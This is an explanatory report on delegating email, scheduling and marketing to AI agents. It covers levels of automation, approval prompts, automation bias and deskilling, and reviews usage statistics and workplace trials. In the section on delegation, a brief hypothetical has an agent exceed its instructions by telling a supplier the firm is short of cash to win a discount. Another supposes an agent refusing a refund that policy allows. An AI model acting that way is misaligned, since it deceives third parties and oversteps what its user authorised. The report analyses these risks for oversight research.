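# AI agents for email, marketing and routine decisions: effects on workers' control and on human oversight

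## Agents, delegation and human oversight: the background

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending a message or changing a budget, as well as produce text. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to a mailbox, a calendar, an advertising account or a web browser. Office workers and firms use agents to sort and answer email, run advertising campaigns, screen job applicants and bargain over prices. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out such a task, including discretion over how to do it.

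Delegation to software raises two concerns that people often confuse. The first is human agency, a person's ability to decide what is done in their name, to see it being done and to change it. The second is human oversight, which means monitoring, checking, stopping or reversing what an automated system does. Engineers and psychologists have studied oversight for more than forty years, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, and much of what they found is relevant to agents that handle email.

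### One email, four levels

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes a basic chatbot, which produces a single output for each query, from an agent, which carries out several steps without a person programming or directing each one. Suppose a supplier asks a purchasing clerk whether Tuesday's delivery can come on Thursday instead. Ordinary rule-based automation can file the message under "Deliveries" or send a stock acknowledgement, because somebody wrote the rule in advance, but it cannot answer the question. A chatbot can write an answer once the clerk pastes the message in, but the clerk has to do everything else. An agent with the right access could check Thursday in the warehouse calendar, find the loading bay taken, offer Friday and amend the order. Agents are attractive because nobody has to list those steps beforehand, but this also means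 that testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, so someone has to judge its conduct while it runs.

The clerk can hand over more or less of the work. At the lowest level, the software suggests short replies, such as "Thursday is fine" and "Sorry, we need it Tuesday", and the clerk picks one or ignores both. At the second level, it drafts the whole message, which the clerk edits and sends. At the third, the agent reads the supplier's email, checks the calendar and writes the answer, but sends it only after the clerk approves a permission prompt, which is a request to a person to allow one specific action. At the fourth, the agent sends the message without waiting for approval. The third level becomes the fourth when the clerk turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action.

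The third level is the standard case of a human in the loop, in which a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. The fourth puts the human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. That label holds only if somebody is watching. For example, an agent might show each outgoing message on a panel and hold it for a minute before sending, but if the clerk is at lunch, nobody is overseeing the agent, even though the formal arrangement hasn't changed.

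An agent with this much freedom can also succeed at something nobody wanted it to do. If a clerk tells it to sort out a late delivery, it might win a discount by telling the supplier that the firm is short of cash. The clerk's reaction is called delegation regret, which means dissatisfaction that an agent went beyond what the user meant to authorise, even when the result was good.

### Approving and deciding

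A worker can approve every action an agent takes and still decide very little. Suppose the clerk's agent handles eighty messages a day at the third level and she clicks "allow" on all of them. Her oversight record is complete, but the software chose which messages needed an answer, which supplier got the free slot on Friday and how apologetic to sound. Each time, it gave her one option to accept or reject, and if she rejected it, she had to write the reply herself.

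A person can also have agency with almost no oversight. Suppose an owner tells an agent to accept any change of date within the same week and pass every other request to her. She has decided quite a lot, though she may never read the resulting emails. Adding approvals to a job can therefore improve oversight, at least formally, while leaving the worker with less to decide.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, described three roles that automation leaves to people: supervisor, monitor and "passive information processor". The last is the approver's role, in which a person observes what a computer controller does and accepts or rejects it. Kaber and Endsley counted this role, like the other two, as out of the loop, because the person no longer plans, selects or carries out anything. Present-day guidance would call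 a clerk in this role a human in the loop, but the clerk is outside it in the earlier sense. "Loop" then meant a control loop, in which someone senses, decides and acts, and now means a chain of sign-offs. Much of the confidence in human review seems to depend on people not noticing this change.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. She pointed out that this leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Those tasks are hard, and automation removes the practice that would prepare anyone for them. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge, because retrieving it from memory depends on how often a person needs it. An operator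 also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was going on.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Making operators keep a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her stronger objection is that a firm installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person is left to judge whether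 its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

On this argument, the better an email agent performs, the less prepared its supervisor will be when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and hold that overseeing them degrades the overseer. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. Likewise, ten years of answering suppliers by hand may make a clerk a fair judge of an agent's replies, but her successor may lack that skill.

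The parts of Bainbridge's argument that apply best to these agents are the loss of practice and the difficulty of checking a system that was adopted for its superior judgement. Other parts apply less well. She wrote about processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, but an unsent email can wait, and she ended by remarking that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit on sustained attention comes from displays where almost nothing happens, whereas an agent in a busy mailbox may produce too much to read.

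Bainbridge described the job of monitoring without the skill to take over as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Doing so gave the operators back control of their work, whether or not it improved output.

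### Types and levels of automation

If full automation has these costs, a designer might automate less, or automate different parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing. An earlier scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, ranked automation in ten levels. The 2000 model separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets the designer set a level for each. Because automation changes what people do rather than just reducing their work, the paper recommends judging a proposed level first by its effects on the person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the risks of its actions.

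The model predicts that an agent's effect on its supervisor depends on which functions it takes over. A clerk should be better able to spot a bad answer if the agent collects the facts about delivery slots and leaves the choice to her than if it also makes the choice. This difference matters more when mistakes are more serious.

Kaber and Endsley worked with a closely related division into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The supplier's email breaks down like this:

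| Level | Monitoring the inbox | Generating possible answers | Selecting one | Sending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a reply | Person | Software, and person if she wishes | Person | Person |
| Draft a reply | Person | Software | Person, by editing | Person |
| Send after approval | Software | Software | Software, subject to a yes or no | Software |
| Send unasked | Software | Software | Software | Software |

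They also ran an experiment in which thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes drifting towards the centre of a screen, with the computer's share of the work set at one of ten levels from none to all. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the student had to take over. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen at random moments and asked the student what was happening. Students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped carry out strategies they had formed themselves, and fewer when it joined in forming the strategy. Whether the student or the computer chose the strategy made no significant difference to the number eliminated.

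That last result casts doubt on how much permission prompts can help, since selecting is the only function they leave to the person. But it is weak evidence for a general claim, because the students were playing something close to a video game, and the number of boxes they dealt with doesn't measure how many errors they caught. In a later exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The levels are useful for describing who does what, but less reliable for predicting how well a given office will cope.

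### Situation awareness

These strands are connected by situation awareness, a concept from Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied pilots and other operators since the 1990s. It means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what will follow, well enough to step in. People pick up much of this knowledge by doing a task themselves, but when they watch software do it, they have to make a deliberate effort to acquire it and often don't. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) attributes this loss of awareness, known as the out-of-the-loop problem, to poor displays, complacency and lapses of vigilance, and reduced mental engagement. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft then fell almost to the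 sea before he recovered it.

Endsley predicts that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. On this view, after three months of faultless delivery emails, the clerk is less likely to notice that the agent has begun promising Friday slots the warehouse no longer has. Endsley cites, among other evidence, a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Accident reviews leave out flights on which a pilot stepped in successfully, so the figure shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

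Endsley adds two difficulties specific to AI. A system that has learned from data has no rules that a user can inspect, as she could with a mail rule. The system may also change over time, so that what she has learned from experience about its errors goes out of date without her knowing.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency. A worker who says she feels in control of her agent is therefore describing her experience of the job, which is weak evidence about whether she would catch a mistake.

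### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. For example, a manager might approve an AI agent's refusal of a refund that company policy allows. Parasuraman and Riley linked overreliance on automation to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Endsley attributes automation bias partly to anchoring, in which people start from the recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree with it, rather than working out their own answer and comparing the two.

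Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar permission prompts. A clerk might read the morning's first prompts carefully but by the fortieth be clicking "allow" without looking at the recipient's name. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, and it takes longer to show. An account manager whose agent has answered every complaint for a year might discover during an outage that she no longer knows how to write to an angry customer. These problems need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but automation bias can affect someone fresh on the first message of the day, and rest does not restore a lost skill.

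### Four questions

The theory suggests four things to ask wherever a person hands work to an agent.

1. Who decides? A click of approval does not settle this. It depends on who picked out the task, produced the options and chose among them, and on who set the limits within which the agent acts.
2. What does the person see? A clerk who sees only a polished reply knows less than one who also sees the calendar entry behind it, and seeing it after the message has gone is different from seeing it before.
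3. Can the person stop or undo the action? A calendar entry is easy to change back. An email that the supplier has read is not, and a stop button is of use only to someone who is there in time to press it.
4. How often does the person catch an error? Approval rates cannot answer this, because a careful reviewer of a faultless agent and a reviewer who reads nothing will both approve everything. Someone has to know which actions were wrong and count how many the reviewer stopped.

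## Which tasks workers hand to agents

The companies that sell agents have the most detailed records of what people delegate to agents, but they see only their own customers' use and choose what to publish. Surveys include people missing from these records, but they measure what people would be willing to delegate, which may not match what they delegate when they are busy. Some firms also publish accounts of how their own staff work, and the most detailed of these come from firms that sell AI.

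### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, drawn in late 2025 and early 2026 from traffic on the company's API, the interface that lets other firms build its Claude models into their own software. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as opening a file, searching a calendar or sending a message.

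Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. These figures suggest that the typical agent in early 2026 was editing code, and that it was still unusual for an office worker such as a purchasing clerk to have an agent handling email.

Agents also handled office tasks, sometimes with very little human direction. The researchers grouped similar calls and scored each group from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to operate independently of explicit instructions. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, and agents that watched a mailbox and alerted staff to urgent business messages scored 7.5. Both scored only 1.7 for risk. Restaurant bookings scored between 3 and 4 for autonomy. Anthropic listed the reminder and mailbox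 groups as examples of high autonomy, so they are not typical of office agents. They still show that firms already let software handle some correspondence unprompted.

Three other figures from the sample seem reassuring. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

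### What the percentages count

Claude made these classifications from each call and its surrounding context, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Where they could check the results, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a customer's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

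The 73% figure could also be too low, because a firm may have someone read an agent's drafts after they leave the API, where Anthropic cannot see it. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the true share of calls with human review could be above or below 73%. "In some way" could also cover both a clerk who reads every outgoing message and one who gives an instruction and never checks the result.

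A bigger problem for anyone interested in email is that the data count calls rather than tasks. Suppose the clerk's agent reads a supplier's message, opens the warehouse calendar, looks up the order, amends it and sends a reply. Only the last of those five calls is irreversible, so the count is 20% even though the task as a whole ends in an action that can't be undone. A coding agent that edits the same files two hundred times adds two hundred reversible calls to the total. Anthropic acknowledges that its method over-represents work of this kind, and it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. The 0.8% figure, roughly 8,000 calls, is therefore weak evidence of how often a delegated email job ends in something the worker can't take back. Some of those calls may also have had no real-world effect, since the logs don't distinguish live use from tests.

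People seem to be less involved in complex work, which is the hardest to check. In the sample, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. It also suggests that harder tasks may come from experienced users, who turn on auto-approve more often in its coding agent, Claude Code, but also interrupt it more often.

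### How much of a task people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user gives Claude a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over the task but sends corrections. Augmentation includes learning about a subject, working on a task with Claude over several rounds, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

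*Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that directive conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, rose from 27% of the total in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. The figures exclude Claude Code and the API. In a typical directive conversation, a clerk might ask for a reply to a supplier and copy out the answer. She has delegated the writing but still sends the message herself, so the rise is not evidence that people let agents act without them.

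Anthropic had changed the classification model in the meantime, which could have produced part of the increase. When the researchers reclassified the August data with the older model, total automation was 45% instead of 49%, but directive use had still risen significantly.

The next edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), found a partial reversal by November 2025. Directive conversations had fallen back to 32%, and augmentation was again the larger group.

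| Claude.ai conversations | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report (late 2024 to January 2025) | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that by February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. A forecast that extended the 2025 rise in automation would have been wrong within three months. But these shares do not show that people were delegating less overall, because coding work was moving from the chatbot to the API, where workflows are more automated.

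The Index's labels are based on how much the person and the model go back and forth, which is related to human agency but isn't the same thing. The latest edition, from June 2026, gives as an example of automation a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual (Anthropic, 2026). That user has decided what the email is about, judged the draft and changed its tone. She is at the second of the clerk's four levels, where the software drafts and the person edits.

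The June report has better evidence on who makes the choices within a task. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took thirteen rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points when sessions ran on the same model, Sonnet, so differences between models don't fully explain it.

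This suggests that the product people use affects how much they decide, perhaps more than the model's ability does. Self-selection could explain some of it, though, because someone who writes a blog post in a coding tool is probably a programmer used to handing over whole jobs.

Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give it directive tasks and more likely to work through several versions. The longer-term group excludes everyone who tried Claude and gave up, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that people hand over more as they get used to AI.

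### Email, scheduling and marketing

Anthropic found that 7% of work conversations in the chatbot and Cowork mainly produced an email draft. Documents and reports were the most common output, at 20%, and explanations were next, at 9%. Requests for help with business correspondence followed the working day, with a slight peak between 10 and 11 a.m. Because the Index labels each conversation by its main output, these figures capture writing much better than sorting, forwarding or scheduling. They also do not show whether anyone sent the drafts.

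Businesses that use the API seem to be going further. The share of API traffic that matched office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that firms are automating email management, document processing, customer records and scheduling. This figure cannot be compared directly with the tool-call sample, because the Index sorts work by the occupation that normally does it, while the tool-call study sorted it by field.

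Workflows for business sales and outreach made up a small share of API traffic, but that share at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. According to Anthropic, these workflows included researching potential customers, filling in missing customer data and drafting cold emails. Campaigns that run inside an advertising platform's own automated system would not appear in this traffic data.

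Use of OpenAI's agent Codex has also spread from coding to office work. OpenAI released Codex for programmers in April 2025 and later opened it to other kinds of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's usage records and found that weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than among developers. People in sales, marketing and recruiting mostly used Codex to produce documents and similar material.

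Few people outside technical jobs had made the change, however. At customer firms, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal worker's combined Codex and ChatGPT text, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. Across all legal workers' text, Codex's share was 17.6%, because the few who used it used it heavily. A department average can therefore hide the difference between one lawyer who delegates a lot and several colleagues who delegate nothing.

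The tasks were also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of individual users in December 2025 gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and that 25.6% did so by May 2026. A model made those estimates from the text of the requests, using a small sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The rise is steep enough that moderate errors in the estimates would hardly matter, but the estimates describe what people asked for and don't show whether Codex completed it. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

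*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied a consumer product, the search company Perplexity's browser agent, which can act on websites for its user. Personal use made up 55% of queries, professional use 30% and education 16%. Ten of the 90 task types accounted for 55% of queries. Users tended to stay with the kinds of task they had started with, but over longer periods they moved towards more cognitive topics.

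The Perplexity figures and the tool-call sample do not contradict each other. Developers build on an API, so its traffic contains a lot of code, whereas anyone with a browser can ask an agent to compare flights. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, draws a compatible conclusion from earlier research: people use agents in many fields, but agents that can take actions are found mostly in computer-based work. Neither company's data can show the share of email that workers delegate, and no published records come close to showing it.

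### Which firms use agents

Organisations have taken up agents much faster than individuals have. Johnston and colleagues looked at people who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period up to June 2026, and found that 17.3% of those with business accounts used Codex at least once, compared with under 1% of those with personal accounts. Almost all of OpenAI's own staff used Codex every week, but they had no limits on use, plenty of training and colleagues who had built the product.

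These percentages describe only users at firms that already pay OpenAI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to financial data on public companies. American adopters tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research, sales and administration. People of all ranks and functions in those firms used the product, and workers early in their careers used it especially heavily. Writing and communication were among the main tasks. Most of this is chatbot use, and counting it as adoption of agents would inflate the total. The boundary between chatbots and agents isn't sharp, though, since about a fifth of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used at least one external tool, according to Johnston and colleagues.

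Firms' accounts of themselves are harder to assess. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Sales staff closed more deals per person, and the company processed more contracts. However, an hour of agent time is not equal to an hour of a person's time, because one employee can run several agents at once and some of what they produce may be useless. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer in its use of AI agents.

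Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Their accounts are useful for understanding what changes inside a firm after it adopts AI, but they can't show how many firms have adopted it, because every company in the study was an Anthropic customer.

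### What people say they want

In 2025, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked American workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own occupations. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations and used a five-level measure called the Human Agency Scale. At the first level, an AI agent does the task alone; at the third, the person and the agent are equal partners; and at the fifth, the task depends on continuous human involvement. AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks technically needed. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers most often preferred an equal partnership, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than the experts considered necessary.

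That gap may exist because workers know things about their jobs that the experts do not, enjoy the task, or are protecting their position. The experts' ratings also depend on what AI could do in 2025. As models improve, the technical need for a person falls, so the gap will widen even if workers' wishes do not change.

Wheeler and colleagues extended the question beyond paid work. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, using 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from household management to personal finance. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario in each area, which makes about 2,600 judgements, or fewer than 60 per scenario. This is enough to compare areas with some confidence, but comparisons between individual tasks are less reliable.

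Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional matters. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Worries about privacy varied a lot between areas but did not predict people's preferences once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

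In their written answers, participants often favoured what the paper calls bounded autonomy. They were happy for an agent to do much of a task as long as they stayed involved, kept watch or had the final say. The paper opens with an invented example of this. A woman named Maya taps once to approve an email to her landlord, a cheaper flight, a cancelled subscription and a recipe, but hesitates when the agent offers to negotiate her pay. Like the clerk who clicks "allow" on eighty messages, Maya has the final say but makes few of the decisions behind what she approves.

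Anthropic's users expressed a similar mix of wishes. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, over half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Programmers and managers were heavily over-represented, and only 12% of respondents were women.

### Where wishes and use diverge

Communication is among the tasks people are most willing to delegate, but it makes up a small part of what agents do. The most likely reason is that it is harder to check than code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that verifying an agent's output may take considerable effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Email has a milder form of this problem, since a clerk may learn that a reply was too blunt only when the supplier stops answering. If this explanation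 is right, whether workers delegate email depends less on persuading them to accept the idea than on giving them a way to tell whether the agent handled it well.

At work, by contrast, AI use is more automated than workers say they want. Wheeler's respondents were relatively reluctant to automate professional tasks, and Shao's workers mostly wanted a partnership, but in August 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai. That share has since fallen, though API use remains far more directive than chat. In a chatbot, workers choose how much to hand over, and the near-even split looks something like the partnership they say they want. Through an API, a developer or manager sets up the workflow, and the customer service worker whose task it was may have had no say in it. Surveys of workers' preferences are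 a poor guide to such cases because the workers are not the ones delegating.

It's less clear whether people keep the final say they ask for. The 73% of tool calls with some human involvement looks like a rough match, but that category doesn't separate making a decision from glancing at the output. The volume of output also makes it harder to keep the final say. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even the non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many of those employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents instead.

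## Email assistants and workers' time: a trial across firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Usage records show which tasks people give to AI, but they don't reliably show how much people gain from it, because workers who take up a tool may differ from those who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem. The trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Outlook for email, Teams for meetings and Word for documents. Copilot mostly summarised and drafted, which puts it at the second of the four levels described for the purchasing clerk.

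### Who got the tool, and what the researchers counted

Microsoft ran the experiment with firms during Copilot's early rollout. Each firm chose how many of its licences would be allocated at random, then recruited workers to take part. A firm that set aside 50 licences had to recruit at least 100 workers, so no more than half the workers could get one. The rest formed the comparison group, though some may have used other AI tools. These firms had bought Copilot early and the workers had agreed to join a study of it, so both may have been keener on AI than average.

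The researchers measured time using activity logs from Microsoft's software, rather than asking workers to estimate their own hours. They grouped the logged actions into sessions, each of which ended after a gap in activity (15 minutes in Word). Logs are more reliable than memory, but they measure attention only roughly. If the clerk opens a message every few minutes while checking stock in another program, some of the stock-checking may count as email. If Copilot then helps her clear the same messages in one go, her measured email time could fall by more than the time she saved on reading and writing.

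The estimated time saving depends heavily on the measure used. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that workers offered Copilot spent 12 minutes less a week reading email, a fall of 7%. The later paper found that their total time in Outlook fell by more than an hour. Most of that saving was therefore not time spent reading. The two results are compatible because total time also includes writing and the pauses within a session.

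*Generative AI in Real World Workplaces* (Jaffe and colleagues, 2024), a review of Microsoft's research on Copilot, acknowledged that the company had funded all of the work and had a commercial interest in showing that Copilot makes workers more productive. Random allocation and automatic logs leave less room for that interest to affect the results than a customer survey would, and the researchers did publish several findings of no effect.

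### Being offered Copilot and using it

The trial produced two estimates of how much time Copilot saves. One is the effect of being offered the tool, which is the average difference between workers who got a licence and those who did not, including licence holders who never used it. This was a saving of 1.4 hours of email a week, or 12%, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the latest version of the paper.

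The other estimate is of the effect of using Copilot. Researchers can't find this by comparing users with non-users, because users chose to use it and may, for instance, have had the fullest inboxes. They assume that a licence makes no difference to someone who never uses it, and attribute the whole saving to those who do. Suppose 100 workers get licences and save an average of 1.4 hours a week each, or 140 hours in total. If 80 of them use Copilot, the saving is 1.75 hours per user. The paper's estimate is similar, at two hours less on email each week, a cut of about 17%, for the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial.

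A May 2025 version of the paper estimated a much larger effect of use, 3.6 hours or 31%, although its estimate for the offer was almost the same, at 1.3 hours. Most of the difference comes from the definition of a user. The May version counted only people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, which its two estimates imply was about 36% of licence holders, so it divided a similar total saving among fewer than half as many people. Occasional users presumably saved some time too, and this method attributes their savings to the regular users, so 3.6 hours is probably too high.

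A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone should look at the effect of offering the tool, since some licences will go unused. The two-hour figure is more relevant to a worker who already intends to use the tool.

The May version also gives results for other activities:

| Weekly average | Before the trial | Effect of the offer | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in Outlook | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
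| Time in Outlook outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
| "Concentration time" | 26.2 hours | +1.4 hours | +4.0 hours |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | No clear change | No clear change |

Concentration time means blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook activity. It rose partly because workers dealt with their email in fewer sessions. It is an imperfect measure of concentration, since a worker who spends half an hour in a chat window could count as concentrating.

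Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to do so, which suggests that they did not save time by ignoring people. These figures don't measure the quality of the replies.

### Why meetings stayed the same

Workers used Copilot more often in Teams than in any other application, yet their meeting time did not fall. For workers offered the tool, meeting time rose by an estimated five minutes or so a week, with a margin of error running from roughly no change to an increase of ten minutes. That estimate is precise enough that a saving like the one in email would have shown up clearly.

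The first of two explanations the paper considers is that people do more of something when it becomes easier. If Copilot takes good notes, a team may start using meetings for brainstorming that its members used to do separately, and the extra meetings would cancel out the time saved. That should have changed the mix of meetings, but the researchers found no change in the time spent in recurring ones.

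They favour the second explanation, that meetings require coordination. The clerk doesn't need anyone's agreement to read a summary of a supplier's messages, start a reply from a draft or stop checking email after six. But she can't shorten the Monday stock meeting by herself, because the warehouse manager and the sales team expect it to last an hour. She can still arrive late or leave early, and workers with Copilot did so in slightly more of their meetings, an increase of half a percentage point from a base of 31%.

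Workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot did not change their meetings more than other workers did, as would be expected if coordination were the obstacle. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because so few colleagues had the tool. Even in the half of the sample with the higher share of licensed close colleagues, that share averaged only 37%, which for many workers meant one person. A fair test would need whole teams to have Copilot.

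Shared documents were a partial exception. When at least one colleague had also worked on a document, regular Copilot users finished it about three days sooner, 25% less than the average of twelve days. The researchers suggest Copilot helped people keep up with one another's edits. Only 1,910 of the workers produced such documents, so this result is less certain than the one for email.

### What this implies for agents that send

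The trial shows that a worker can save an hour or two a week while still deciding what to send, but it can't show how much more she would save by giving up that decision. An agent that sends messages unasked removes the work of editing and approving them, but someone has to deal with its mistakes. An agent that can delete or send messages by itself may do damage that takes longer to repair than answering a week's email.

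The finding that workers sent the same number of replies may not hold for agents either. Each reply in the trial took a person some time, which gave her a reason not to write unnecessary ones, and an agent doesn't have that limit. If the clerk's agent thanks every supplier for every confirmation, she may spend less time on email while the suppliers spend more.

The trial also did not measure oversight. A clerk who reads only a summary of a long exchange might miss that the supplier raised the price in the third message. Her time in Outlook would not reveal the mistake, and she would look more efficient because she skipped the original. A firm that judges an assistant by hours saved therefore can't tell whether workers are using it carefully.

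In June 2026, CBS News' *Can an AI agent cover for you while you're at the beach?* reported that, according to the consultancy Korn Ferry, some companies already go beyond drafting and use agents to handle basic correspondence and schedule meetings while employees are on holiday. The article doesn't give the number of companies or any measure of how well the agents do. Unless a colleague watches the agent, it is working at the clerk's fourth level with no human on the loop.

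### ActivTrak's opposite result

By contrast, ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* reported that people spent 104% more time on email and 145% more on chat and messaging after they began using AI. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer activity, compared the behaviour of 10,584 users in the 180 days before and the 180 days after they started. The users came from 376 companies, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Fortune's *AI isn't reducing workloads, it's straining employees* (2026) took these widely reported figures as evidence that AI adds to menial tasks and takes time away from deep-focus work.

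The comparison does not support that conclusion, because people don't start using AI at random moments. A clerk promoted to head of purchasing will get more email, and she may also try a chatbot for the first time because she has more to do. A before-and-after comparison would count all of the extra email as an effect of AI. In a randomised trial, promotions should be about equally common among people with and without a licence, so they do not distort the result.

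The increases are also so large that AI is unlikely to have caused all of them. If ActivTrak's users had started with 11.7 hours of email a week, as workers in the Copilot trial did, they would have ended with about 24. Time rose in every category of work application, by between 27% and 346%, so the total rose by at least 27%, which would turn a fully recorded 40-hour week into more than 50 hours. More plausibly, the software recorded only part of these people's work at first, and some of the increase came from recording more of it or from work moving onto the computer.

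ActivTrak also found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, which is under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. So little use seems unlikely to double a user's own email. It could still add to other people's email, because someone can use a chatbot to produce a long message in seconds that ten colleagues then have to read.

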